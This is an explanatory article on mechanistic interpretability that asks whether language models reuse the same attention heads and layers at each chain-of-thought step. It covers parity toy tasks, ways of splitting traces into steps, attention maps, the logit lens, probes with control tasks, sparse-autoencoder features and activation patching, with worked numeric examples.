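# Do language models repeat the same internal computation at each reasoning step? Attention heads and layers followed from step to step

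## What does it mean to follow a model's parts through its reasoning steps?

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given a problem that takes several steps, it can write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that explains a network's behaviour in terms of its internal parts. Researchers have followed individual parts from one reasoning step to the next to find out whether the same parts carry out each step in the same way or the work moves to other parts. Most of their evidence comes from small models trained for the purpose and from open models with up to some tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so it bears only indirectly on the largest systems.

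### How a transformer produces a token

Almost every current language model is a transformer, a design that *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes from input to output. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. The vectors then go through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which copy information from earlier token positions to the current one, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the information at each position separately.

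An attention head computes a query vector from the current position and a key vector from every position up to and including that one. It scores how well the query matches each key, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to compute a weighted sum of a third set of vectors, the values. If nearly all the weight falls on one earlier token, the head in effect copies something from that token, and researchers say that it attends there.

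Heads and MLPs add their results to the vector instead of replacing it. Write $h^{(l)}$ for the vectors that enter layer $l$. Leaving out a rescaling that most models also apply, the layer computes

$$h^{(l+0.5)} = h^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attention}_l(h^{(l)}), \qquad h^{(l+1)} = h^{(l+0.5)} + \mathrm{MLP}_l(h^{(l+0.5)}).$$

The residual stream is the running vector at each position. According to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), the stream after any layer equals the starting vector plus everything the components have added so far, and components pass information to each other only through this stream. Researchers can therefore follow a single component (a head, an MLP or a whole layer) because its contribution is one term in a sum. They can read that term by itself, or remove it and let the later layers compute from what remains.

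After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a prediction of the next token. Each run from input to prediction is called a forward pass. The model then appends the new token to its input and runs again, so a chain of thought of two hundred tokens takes two hundred forward passes.

Training fixes the weights, so the same heads and MLPs run at every token, whatever the model is writing. The question is therefore whether each component does the same job at every reasoning step, judged by what it reads, what it adds, and whether the result depends on it. Layer order also limits what a head can read. A head in layer 5 can read what earlier positions held when they entered layer 5, but not what layer 20 later computed there. In an ordinary transformer, a result from a late layer gets back to the early layers only if the model writes it down as a token.

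### Why one forward pass cannot hold many steps

In *Iteration Head*, Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024) use toy problems that make the difficulty easy to see. Each problem, called an iterative task, has an input sequence $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ and a state $s$ that changes by a fixed rule, $s_t = F(s_{t-1}, x_t)$. In parity, the simplest useful case, the inputs are zeros and ones, and the state starts at 0 and flips whenever the input is 1. For the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the states are 1, 1, 0, 1. Step 3, for example, takes the state 1 and the input 1 and returns 0.

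Cabannes and colleagues describe several ways a transformer could do this. It could use one layer per step, with each layer updating the state from the layer below. It could compute every state from scratch, using the whole input, which needs no extra layers but repeats a lot of work. Or it could write each state out as a token, so that the next forward pass only has to update the last state once.

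The one-layer-per-step method runs out of layers when a problem has too many steps, because a model has a fixed number of layers. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) state that a model's depth limits how many operations it can do one after another in a single pass, and that writing $T$ tokens raises this limit to about $T$. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) likewise treats each written token as a kind of recurrent state that carries information from one pass to the next.

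The formal version compares transformers with circuits of logic gates. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, a transformer in a single pass can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class that circuits of constant depth and moderate size can solve if they can also take majority votes. Kolaitis and Sengupta survey results for models that write tokens before answering. If the number of written tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the model remains within TC⁰. If it grows as a polynomial, an idealised transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. Most theorists believe the second class is larger than the first, but nobody has proved it. A proof looks distant because techniques for separating the traditional complexity classes are still missing, as Lance Fortnow wrote in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026).

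Writing out intermediate steps can make a model much more accurate. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment in which a model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of a set of school math problems with intermediate steps and 5.2% after being trained to answer without them. Those accuracies are long out of date, but they show how much the steps helped a model of that size.

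The order of the inputs makes no difference to parity, so a model can add up the ones in parallel and check whether the total is odd, without passing through the intermediate states. Li and colleagues report that one layer is enough in practice, although Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) name parity as a problem that fixed depth rules out in *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of research on multi-step reasoning. Order does matter when composing a long series of permutations, and theorists conjecture that no shallow method exists for that problem. Because some problems that people solve in steps have shortcuts like the one for parity, a correct answer is weak evidence that the model took the steps.

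### What counts as a step

Studies in this area use "step" to mean four different things, so a finding about one cannot be assumed to hold for the others.

The most familiar kind of step is a piece of written reasoning, though its size varies. In the parity task, a step is a single token. In *How to think step-by-step*, Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024) gave the open model Llama-2 7B puzzles about invented creatures. For example, the model was told that Max is a lempus, that lempuses are tumpuses and that tumpuses are bright, and had to work out whether Max is bright. The researchers divided each written solution into ten subtasks. Some choose the next fact to use, while others copy a fact or infer a new one. One sentence of the solution can contain two subtasks.

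A step can also be a layer or group of layers within one forward pass. To name the birthplace of the woman who wrote *Emma* without first writing out intermediate steps, a model has to identify Jane Austen within the pass and then retrieve her birthplace. Pan and colleagues survey experiments in which early layers identify a connecting fact like this and later layers use it.

A looped model runs the same block of layers several times for each token, and each pass through the block is one step. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) compares this looping with written steps as two ways of adding computation.

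Finally, a step can be a hidden vector. Models with a latent chain of thought feed vectors back to themselves instead of written tokens. The number of vectors need not match the number of steps in the problem. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) studied a model that produced six vectors even for two-step problems. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) also counts looped transformers as a form of latent thought, so the terms overlap.

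The meaning of repetition depends on what counts as a step. If a step is a written token, a loop pass or a hidden vector, the same weights run each time, so the same head can do the same job again. But the layers of an ordinary transformer each have their own weights. When the steps are layers, a head in layer 8 cannot run again in layer 12, and only the same kind of operation can recur, carried out by a different head that has learned to do something similar.

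### Rival accounts of the work inside

Suppose a model solves a parity problem by writing out its steps, and a researcher picks out one attention head that seems to matter at step 3. There are four main accounts of what that head might be doing.

The simplest account is that the same components do the same job at every step. An attention head fetches input 3 at step 3 just as it fetched input 2 at step 2, and the MLP after it applies the same rule to whatever it receives. Cabannes and colleagues call this kind of attention circuit an iteration head.

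Dutta and colleagues found that the sets of attention heads for their three kinds of subtask overlapped considerably. They had thought it natural to expect a separate circuit for each kind, meaning a different set of connected components that together carry out the task.

A third possibility is that several routes run in parallel, with no clear order among them. Dutta and colleagues found that several heads write the same answer token at once, some drawing on the original question and others on the reasoning already written. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises their result as two pathways, a shortcut and the step-by-step procedure, that meet in the later layers.

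The last account is that the model reaches its answer by a shortcut alone, and the steps don't contribute to it. Pan and colleagues report several cases of this. Some models answer a two-part factual question from a direct association between its first and last terms, without forming the fact that connects them. Others treat arithmetic operations as if their order did not matter, and their accuracy drops sharply when the premises come in random order.

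The accounts predict different things for the head at step 3:

| Account | Recording the head at step 3 | Removing the head at step 3 only |
|---|---|---|
| Same components, same job | It attends to input 3, after attending to input 2 at step 2 | State 3 becomes a coin flip; step 4 works if it starts from the correct state |
| Different components for different steps | It adds something useful at step 3 and little at steps 2 and 4 | State 3 suffers, but the same removal at step 2 does nothing |
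| Parallel routes | Other heads deliver the same information at the same time | Little or no harm until several routes go together |
| Shortcut | Any trace of state 3 has no effect on the final answer | The written state may change, but the final answer stays correct |

Removing the part only at step 3 does not separate the first two accounts in the table, because both predict harm there. The experimenter has to repeat the removal at other steps. In parity, one wrong state also makes every later state wrong, even if the model does all its later updates correctly. To judge step 4 fairly, the experimenter must first put the correct state back into the text.

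A removal that does no harm is also hard to interpret, because other components can make up for the one that was switched off. Dutta and colleagues point to this problem, which earlier researchers named the hydra effect. A head may therefore contribute at every step and still look dispensable. A real model also doesn't have to fit one row of the table. In the two-step problems that Liang and Pan studied, the model built the intermediate state in its hidden vectors, but the last input skipped that step and reached the answer directly.

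### Four tests for repeated computation

Each kind of evidence can mislead when taken alone, so a claim that a model repeats a computation ought to pass four tests. The tests give a common basis for comparing experiments that used different models, tasks and units. They are not an agreed standard in the field, and few of the studies were designed to meet all four.

1. The same component recurs. The head that matters at step 3 also matters at steps 2 and 4, and does not merely belong to the same layer or resemble another head.
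2. It acts at the matching point of each step. If it fetches an input just before the model writes state 2, it does so just before the model writes state 3.
3. It carries the content of that step. At step 3 its output reflects the value of input 3, and changes when that input changes.
4. Removing it at that step harms that step. The damage shows in state 3 itself, and not only in the final answer.

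The first two tests are the easiest to pass by accident. A head that always attends to the previous token recurs at every step with consistent timing, but it would do the same in text that involves no reasoning, such as a recipe. Such a head fails the third test unless the previous token happens to hold what the step needs. Holding the right content is still not enough, because a model can hold information that it never uses, and only the fourth test checks for use.

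A useful component can fail the third test. Some heads supply information that every step needs in the same form, such as the position where the input ends. Their output hardly changes from step to step, but the procedure breaks without them. In such cases, it makes sense to apply the tests to the whole circuit and check whether some part of it carries what is new at each step. When the steps are successive layers, the first test has to be weaker and can only show whether different components perform the same operation.

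## How is a component's activity read at each step?

A researcher can run the first three of the four tests, for recurrence, timing and content, without intervening in the model. Attention maps show which tokens a head attends to, the logit lens shows which next tokens its output makes more likely, and probes (small trained classifiers) test whether a given fact can be decoded from the model's internal vectors. Before using any of these tools, the researcher has to decide where one step ends and the next begins.

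### Marking off the steps

Dividing the model's output into steps is easy when the task has a fixed template. In parity, step 3 is the third token the model writes. Free-form reasoning has no such template. *TRACES* (2026), a paper on stopping a model's reasoning early, sorts the existing methods into four groups by where they divide the text: at tokens or sentences, at paragraphs, at special markers or jumps in the model's uncertainty, or where a second model marks a boundary. It reports no consensus on what a step is.

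Many researchers split a reasoning trace into steps at blank lines, since reasoning models tend to leave one between thoughts. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) supports this by citing a large set of human-annotated solutions in which the breaks often fell where the solver moved to a new subgoal, but notes that direct validation is limited. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) provides some direct validation, reporting that 82.2% of paragraphs in its annotated traces contained a single kind of thinking and about 16% contained two. On a sample of 100 traces, splitting at sentences instead raised the share of pieces with a single kind of thinking from 73.2% to 89.0%, and the number of pieces per trace from 112 to about 182.

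Blank lines can also fall in the middle of a piece of code, an algebraic derivation or a list of cases. To reduce such errors, *Reasoning Jury* (2026) splits the text at a blank line only if it follows punctuation that ends a sentence. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) treated each sentence as a step, because a token is too small to be a coherent step and a paragraph may contain several. Their traces, from an open reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens, or about 29 tokens per step. OpenAI's GPT-4o then labelled each sentence by its function, such as recalling a fact or carrying out a calculation.

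Another model can both split the trace into steps and label them. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) prompts a model to insert step markers without changing a word, and allows at most ten steps however long the trace is. *Reasoning Jury* warns that such splits can differ between attempts, and that the model may alter the text while copying it.

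A method that takes less compute splits traces into steps by searching for transition words such as "now". *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compares this method with GPT-5 Mini's splits of 545 traces. Of the resulting steps, 91.5% matched and 8.4% should have been split further. These figures measure agreement between the two methods, so both could be wrong in the same places. The transition-word method also needs a new word list for each model studied.

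The way a researcher divides the text into steps can create a pattern. If a new step begins at every "now" or "so", a head that responds to those words will be active at the start of every step. It will pass the tests for recurrence and timing only because of where the researcher divided the text.

The way a trace is cut into steps can also hide a pattern. If a head works in every other sentence, its activity is 1, 0, 1, 0, but merging the sentences in pairs gives 0.5, 0.5. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) merges neighbouring steps to save computation when a trace has more than 100, so a trace of 140 steps becomes 60 single steps and 40 pairs. An alternating pattern would disappear from the paired stretches. To guard against both false and hidden patterns, researchers can repeat the measurement with a second way of cutting that does not depend on the same words.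 They can also repeat it with cuts at random places, where a real pattern should fade.

### Attention maps

An attention map displays the weights that one head uses as it reads. For the token at position $t$, the weight on an earlier position $j$ is

$$\alpha_{t\to j} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{i \le t}\exp(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_k})},$$

where $q_t$ is the query vector, $k_j$ is a key vector and $d_k$ is the number of entries in each. The map has one row for each reading token.

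For a trace of 4,200 tokens, that makes almost nine million weights per head. Bogdan and colleagues shrink the map by averaging over every pair of tokens in two sentences. If step $a$ has $|a|$ tokens and step $b$ has $|b|$, the entry for $a$ reading $b$ is

$$A_{ab} = \frac{1}{|a||b|}\sum_{t \in a}\sum_{j \in b}\alpha_{t\to j}.$$

*From Reasoning to Answer* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) averages attention weights over the reading tokens but sums them over the tokens being read. Its figure is $|b|$ times larger than an average over both, where $|b|$ is the number of tokens being read, and this difference can reverse a conclusion.

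For example, a text might have three steps of two, four and two tokens. The first token of step 3 puts an attention weight of 0.20 on each token of step 1, 0.12 on each token of step 2 and 0.12 on itself. The second token of step 3 puts 0.16 on each token of step 1, 0.12 on each token of step 2 and 0.10 on each token of step 3. The tokens of step 2 split their attention equally, on average, between step 1 and step 2. Each cell below gives the total weight, then the average per token, counting a token's weight on later tokens as zero.

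| Reading step | Step 1 (2 tokens) | Step 2 (4 tokens) | Step 3 (2 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 1.00; 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 2 | 0.50; 0.25 | 0.50; 0.125 | 0 |
| Step 3 | 0.36; 0.18 | 0.48; 0.12 | 0.16; 0.08 |

At step 3, the head in the example gives more total attention to step 2 but more attention per token, on average, to step 1. Step 2 has the larger total because it is longer. A head that spread its attention evenly over all available tokens would give about 0.54 to step 2 and about 0.27 to step 1. The head in the example gives less than that to step 2 and more to step 1.

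Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem in models with up to 8 billion parameters. Some heads in the earliest layers seemed to attend heavily to the reasoning while the model wrote its final answer. These heads actually spread their attention almost evenly over earlier tokens such as punctuation and prepositions, and their total attention to the reasoning was large because the reasoning was long.

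Averaging per token corrects for length but can hide a single heavily weighted token. If one number in a forty-token step receives a weight of 0.4 and the other tokens receive almost none, the step's average is about 0.01, lower than that of a four-token step whose tokens receive 0.02 each. Comparing a step's total weight with what it would receive if attention were spread evenly, and checking the largest single weight, helps catch such cases.

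A sentence's position in the trace also distorts its score. Each row of attention weights sums to one, so a late sentence shares that total with more earlier text, which lowers its score. Attention also favours recent text, and a late sentence has only nearby sentences after it, which raises its score. Bogdan and colleagues see no reason for the two effects to cancel. They limited the second by counting only attention between sentences at least four apart, and found no sign that position overturned their results.

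Even an accurate attention map shows only where a head reads, so a researcher also has to examine what the head writes to see how it affects the answer. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) gives the example of a question whose answer is "Yuki" and whose evidence mentions the Eiffel Tower. One head puts 30% of its attention on "Eiffel Tower" but adds almost nothing that favours "Yuki". Another puts only 8% there, but its output strongly favours "Yuki".

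### The logit lens applied to one head

At the end of a forward pass, the model multiplies its final vector by an output matrix $W_U$ to get a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. The logit lens does the same with a vector from an earlier layer:

$$\tilde p_t^{(l)} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_t^{(l)})\big),$$

where LN is the model's final rescaling. In parity, this would show after which layer the correct next state becomes the favoured token.

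To read a single head, researchers take only what that head adds to the residual stream. From position $j$ it adds $\alpha_{t\to j}W_O v_j$, where $v_j$ is the value vector and $W_O$ is the head's own output matrix. Gema and colleagues multiply this by $u_y$, the row of $W_U$ that belongs to token $y$:

$$\phi_{t,j}(y) = \alpha_{t\to j}\; u_y^{\top} W_O v_j.$$

Summing over all positions $j$ gives the head's direct contribution to the score of $y$. *IG-Lens* (2026) calls this direct logit attribution, which works because the output matrix acts separately on what each component adds. The contributions add up exactly only if the researcher holds the final rescaling fixed at its value from the full run.

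One could follow a head through a parity problem by computing, at every step, its contribution to the score for "1" minus its contribution to the score for "0". If the difference is positive whenever the next state is 1 and negative whenever it is 0, the head's output follows the content of the step. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) reports a similar reading in a model that fills a grid with digits. One head lowered a digit's score for every cell of a column if the digit was already in that column, and raised it if the digit was absent.

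Measuring heads' output helped Gema and colleagues find the heads that mattered. They ranked heads by how much the relevant passage contributed to the answer through each head, minus the contribution of the remaining text scaled down to the same length. On Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, disabling the top fifty heads cut a measure of overlap with the correct answer from 0.401 to zero. Disabling the top fifty by attention alone, with the same correction for length, cut it to 0.148. On Gemma-3-27B, however, disabling twenty heads chosen by attention did more damage than disabling twenty chosen by output.

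The lens misses indirect work. A head that fetches input 3 for a later MLP may write it in a form that only the MLP can use. The lens would then show nothing, even though the repeated procedure needs that head. Since late layers have fewer components after them, the method tends to favour late heads. Gema and colleagues checked two models with activation patching, which swaps activations between runs, and the most important heads again lay mostly in the upper layers. But the two methods agreed on only two of the top ten heads in one model and three in the other, so the lens was a better guide to the region than to the individual head.

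In early layers the lens can be wrong, because the model may not yet store information in the form that its output matrix can decode. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that for BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the lens often returned the token the model had just read, in more than half of the layers. This error is especially misleading in step-by-step tasks. At step 3 of parity, for example, the token just read is state 2, so the model would appear to be retaining its last result.

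The tuned lens corrects for this by learning a separate translation for each layer, which is applied before the output matrix. *MicroLens* (2026) describes a newer version that calculates the translation from how small changes in a layer affect the top of the model, averaged over ordinary web text. *Attention Lens* (2023) trains translators on the outputs of single heads, but only for GPT-2 Small, a model many generations old.

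Part of a learned translation's reading may come from its own training rather than from the vector it reads. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) tested for this and concluded that its tuned-lens readings reflected information in the early layers. Researchers can also check a reading by editing the vector and seeing whether the model's output changes accordingly. The *MicroLens* viewer lets them read and edit vectors at any layer and token.

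### Probes and control tasks

The logit lens can find only what resembles a next-token prediction. A probe can look for anything the researcher can label. Liang and Pan used probes to look for intermediate states in a model that reasons in hidden vectors. Their probe was the simplest kind,

$$f(h) = Wh,$$

where $h$ is a vector of 256 numbers from the model and $W$ has one row for each of the 50 possible states. The row with the highest score is the probe's guess. The model itself stays fixed while the probe learns.

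Liang and Pan trained a separate probe for every combination of position, layer and target, which came to 896 probes for inputs of length seven. They trained each probe on 64% of the examples, used another 16% to pick its best version, and measured accuracy on the remaining 20%, where guessing would score 2%. The probes' accuracies show at which positions and layers a state becomes readable and where it becomes harder to read.

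A probe must be tested on sentences from solutions it was not trained on. Sentences from one solution share names, numbers and phrasing, so the probe could otherwise score well by matching these details. When Bogdan and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish their eight sentence types, they put all sentences from a given response in either the training set or the test set. The probe reached an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.71 out of 1, averaged over the types.

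A high score on held-out examples still leaves open whether the model had organised the information or the probe worked it out. To separate these, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The random labels mean nothing to the model, so the probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined

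$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% at naming parts of speech and 71.2% on its control task, a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The hidden layer raised accuracy on the real task by just 0.1 points, and the lower selectivity makes that accuracy much weaker evidence.

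Judging layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change where a stage seems to be. In the older language model that Hewitt and Liang studied, the first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 points against 26.0). They suggest that the first layer may give higher accuracy because it makes each word's identity easier to read.

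*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for a control but objects to using random labels, because memorising them is nothing like a real language task. It proposes comparing the probe with one that reads deliberately altered versions of the model's vectors. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) compared the two controls in English, French and Spanish and found that they largely agreed on which probes to prefer. For reasoning steps, using some control probably matters more than which one is chosen. A sensible control would give each input symbol a random label and check that the probe recovers the true state much better than it recovers the label.

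A control task cannot show that the model uses what the probe finds. Liang and Pan's probes read the intermediate state of a two-step problem from all six hidden vectors with accuracy close to 1. When the researchers replaced the first vector with one from a problem that had a different intermediate state, the model gave that other problem's answer in 80.1% of cases. Replacing the fifth vector had this effect in only 0.5% of cases, and replacing the sixth never did, although the probes could still read the state from both.

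Probes on single heads need the same check. In *Cognitive Mirrors*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o break problems into 3,402 short subquestions, each with a label such as retrieval or calculation that human annotators then checked. They trained a classifier to predict the label from the outputs of all the heads and scored each head by its influence on the prediction. They also attached the average output of a head's layer to that head's output, so its score may partly reflect the other heads in that layer.

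Suppressing the retrieval heads of Llama-3.1-8B left only 8% of its retrieval answers essentially unchanged, compared with 85% when random heads were suppressed. In the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, however, suppressing the calculation heads left 80% of calculation answers unchanged, compared with 70% for random heads, so the heads the probe had picked out affected those answers less than average.

### Features that fire during reasoning

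Some researchers look for reasoning in features, which are directions in the residual stream, and not in whole heads. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each residual vector from a small number of active features, chosen from thousands. To find "reasoning features", researchers usually run the model on reasoning text and ordinary text and keep the features whose activity differs most. A common measure of the gap is Cohen's $d$,

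$$d = \frac{\bar a_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar a_{\text{ordinary}}}{s},$$

the difference between the two average activities divided by their pooled standard deviation.

Reasoning text also uses words such as "wait", "but" and "let" more often than ordinary text does. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether such words were enough to activate the features. They took the 100 features with the largest gaps in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, using open models with up to 12 billion parameters. Into ordinary web text, they inserted a few of the words that activate each feature most strongly. Between 45% and 90% of the features became measurably more active, depending on the combination.

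That range includes small effects. In the combinations involving the researchers' three main models, the share of features with a large effect ran from 23% to 66%, so the inserted words alone did not explain every feature. For features that did not respond to the inserted words, the researchers had another model, Gemini 3 Pro, guess what each feature detected and write counterexamples. Some were texts without reasoning that should activate the feature, and others were paraphrases of reasoning that should not. None of the 248 features tested this way met the researchers' standard for a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to stock phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

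Ma, Liang and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect an autoencoder to capture recurring words more readily than the reasoning around them. Training penalizes the autoencoder for each active feature. A recurring word produces one stable direction, which adds little to the penalty, whereas the reasoning around it varies from problem to problem and spreads over many directions. In their simplified model, the share of this varying part that the autoencoder recovers shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows.

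Their standard was strict because a feature had to hold up under any rewording that kept the meaning. They also tested features one at a time, and say reasoning could still be spread across many features or mixed with word cues in a single feature. The result is evidence against a common way of choosing features, but it doesn't settle whether the models have internal reasoning steps.

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, cite this work as a caution and study attention heads directly, which also means they don't have to train an autoencoder for every version of a model. They accept that one head may mix several roles. Heads, too, may simply be responding to particular words. Zhang and colleagues found heads whose attention moved through the reasoning as the model wrote its answer, and whose path often broke off near "wait" or "alternatively". In one case, a new path began where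 the model had written "let us double-check", without either of those words. This suggests that the heads respond to more than those two words, but they could still be responding to a wider set of phrases.

A better test keeps the wording fixed and changes the content of the step, which is easy in toy tasks. In parity, for example, a researcher can change only input 3, from 0 to 1, so any difference in a head's output at step 3 must come from the new value.

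## How can one test whether a component does the work of a step?

Changing the third input in a parity problem shows whether a head's output changes with that input, but not whether the model uses the output. To test that, a researcher has to change what one component adds during the run, leave the rest alone, and check whether the model still gets the step right. Activation patching replaces the component's output with its output from another run, while ablation removes the output.

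### Activation patching on one step

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes activation patching as three runs. In the clean run, the researcher gives the model the original input and saves its activations. The corrupted run uses an input with a different correct answer. The patched run uses the corrupted input too, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the value saved from the clean run.

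At step 3 of the parity problem, the clean input is 1, 0, 1, 1, and the model has already written the states 1 and 1. Input 3 is a 1, so the next state should be 0. The corrupted text differs only in input 3, which makes the input 1, 0, 0, 1. The written states are still 1 and 1 because the first two inputs have not changed, but state 3 should now be 1.

Suppose a researcher suspects that one head fetches this input. The test, with invented numbers, goes as follows.

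1. In the clean run, the researcher saves the head's output at the position where the model predicts state 3. The logit for "0" is 4 higher than the logit for "1".
2. In the corrupted run, it is 4 lower.
3. In the patched run, with only that head's output replaced at that position, it is 2.4 higher.

Zhang and Nanda rescale the logit difference (LD) so that 0 means no effect and 1 means full recovery:

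$$\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}}-\mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}}-\mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}=\frac{2.4-(-4)}{4-(-4)}=0.8.$$

The patch changed the predicted state from 1 to 0, although the third input in the text is still 0. Repeating the test for every head shows which heads carry input 3 at this step.

The map depends on the pair of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a patch finds only components that deal with the difference between them. If the researcher changed the written state 2 instead of input 3, the patch would find heads that read the previous state. If both were changed, the patch would find nothing, because the two changes cancel and state 3 stays at 0. Patching would also miss a head that marks where the input ends, because its output is the same in both runs.

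### Zero and mean ablation

Ablation needs only one prompt. In zero ablation, the researcher sets the head's output at step 3 to zero, and the later layers compute from what remains. In mean ablation, the researcher replaces the output with its average over many problems. If half of those problems have a 1 as input 3 and half have a 0, the average contains no information about which input was given, but it keeps whatever the head adds on every problem.

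Replacing a head's output with zeros can give a different result from replacing it with its average. If step 3 fails with zeros but not with the average, the head may supply something constant that the later layers need, or the missing term may simply disrupt the model.

Mean ablation works best when the problems share a template. Park and colleagues struggled to find suitable examples to average over because open-ended math prompts differ in length, meaning and phase of reasoning. With the average they used, performance fell from about 60 to about 50 whether they removed a set of reasoning heads or a set of heads taken from the base model. They used zero ablation instead, and present it as a test of how sensitive the model is to losing those heads, not as the only correct way to measure an effect.

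### Sufficient or necessary

The parity example moved a clean activation into a corrupted run. This tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the correct step. Moving a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the component is necessary to keep the step correct. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that these are separate questions, and a component can pass one test and fail the other. With two heads involved in a step, the outcome depends on how they work together:

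| How the heads work together | Clean output of one head into the corrupted run | Corrupted output of one head into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| The step needs both heads | The step stays wrong | The step breaks, whichever head it is |
| Either head is enough | The step recovers, whichever head it is | The step stays correct |

Testing only for sufficiency would miss both heads in the top row, and testing only for necessity would miss both in the bottom row.

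A test of sufficiency also tends to credit late components with work done by earlier ones, because a late component's clean output already reflects what the earlier layers computed in the clean run. For example, a head in layer 20 that only copies a finished result can restore step 3 by itself, even though other components computed that result.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that a successful patch establishes only that changing the patched components is enough to change the output. Changing other components might have the same effect, and the model might not need the patched ones. The paper therefore objects to the way researchers often describe a successful patch, as having found the mechanism behind a behaviour.

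### Patching a chain of thought into the answer

Written reasoning extends over many tokens, so patching from one token tests only a small part of it. For *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (August 2026), Dura, Öztürk and Tekir patched from every token in turn. They studied Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters, on 32 problems from SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic word problems. Half of the problems need one operation and half need two.

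In the clean run, the prompt contained an example with written reasoning, so the model wrote out its own reasoning before reaching the words "The answer is". In the corrupted run, the example gave only an answer, and the prompt supplied "The answer is" after the target question. Both runs therefore had the same phrase just before the answer.

The researchers took one head's output at one reasoning token of the clean run and inserted it into the corrupted run, in place of the same head's output at the position that predicts the answer. They did this separately for every reasoning token, layer and head, which took about 30 seconds per token on one graphics processor.

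They used two measures, both computed at the first token of the answer. Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) compares the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens in the patched run, $P$, with those in the clean run, $Q$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,R)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,R),\qquad R=\tfrac12(P+Q),$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The result is 0 when the two distributions are identical and at most $\ln 2$, about 0.693.

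The margin recovery ratio looks only at the correct token. The margin $M$ is that token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, and the ratio is

$$\mathrm{MRR}=\frac{M_{\text{patched}}-M_{\text{no reasoning}}}{M_{\text{reasoning}}-M_{\text{no reasoning}}}.$$

Suppose that after written reasoning the correct token has a logit of 22 and the highest-scoring wrong token has a logit of 18, a margin of 4. Without reasoning, the logits are 17 and 20, a margin of −3. With the patch, the logits are 19 and 20.6, a margin of −1.6. The ratio is $(-1.6+3)/(4+3)=0.2$. The patch has recovered a fifth of the gap between the first two margins, but the wrong token still has the higher logit.

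Patching one head at a time did not shift the output meaningfully, so Dura and colleagues built sets of heads. They grouped the reasoning tokens by part of speech, averaged each head's effect within each group, and took the three best heads from each. They then combined these heads and removed duplicates, which left about 12 heads per question, and patched them all in a single pass.

They also ran two controls, one that patched in outputs from the reasoning about a different, randomly chosen question and one that patched in random vectors.

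| Patched outputs | Mean JSD from the run with reasoning | Mean margin recovery |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3865 | 0 |
| From the same question | 0.2415 | 0.178 |
| From a different question | 0.2594 | 0.096 |
| Random vectors | 0.4018 | −0.003 |

Patches from a different question, which could not carry the target question's numbers, achieved about 88% of the reduction in divergence but only 54% of the margin recovery. Dura and colleagues conclude that the heads partly encode reusable patterns that support reasoning. The results also fit a more modest explanation, that some of the shift may concern what kind of token should come next and have little to do with a calculated result.

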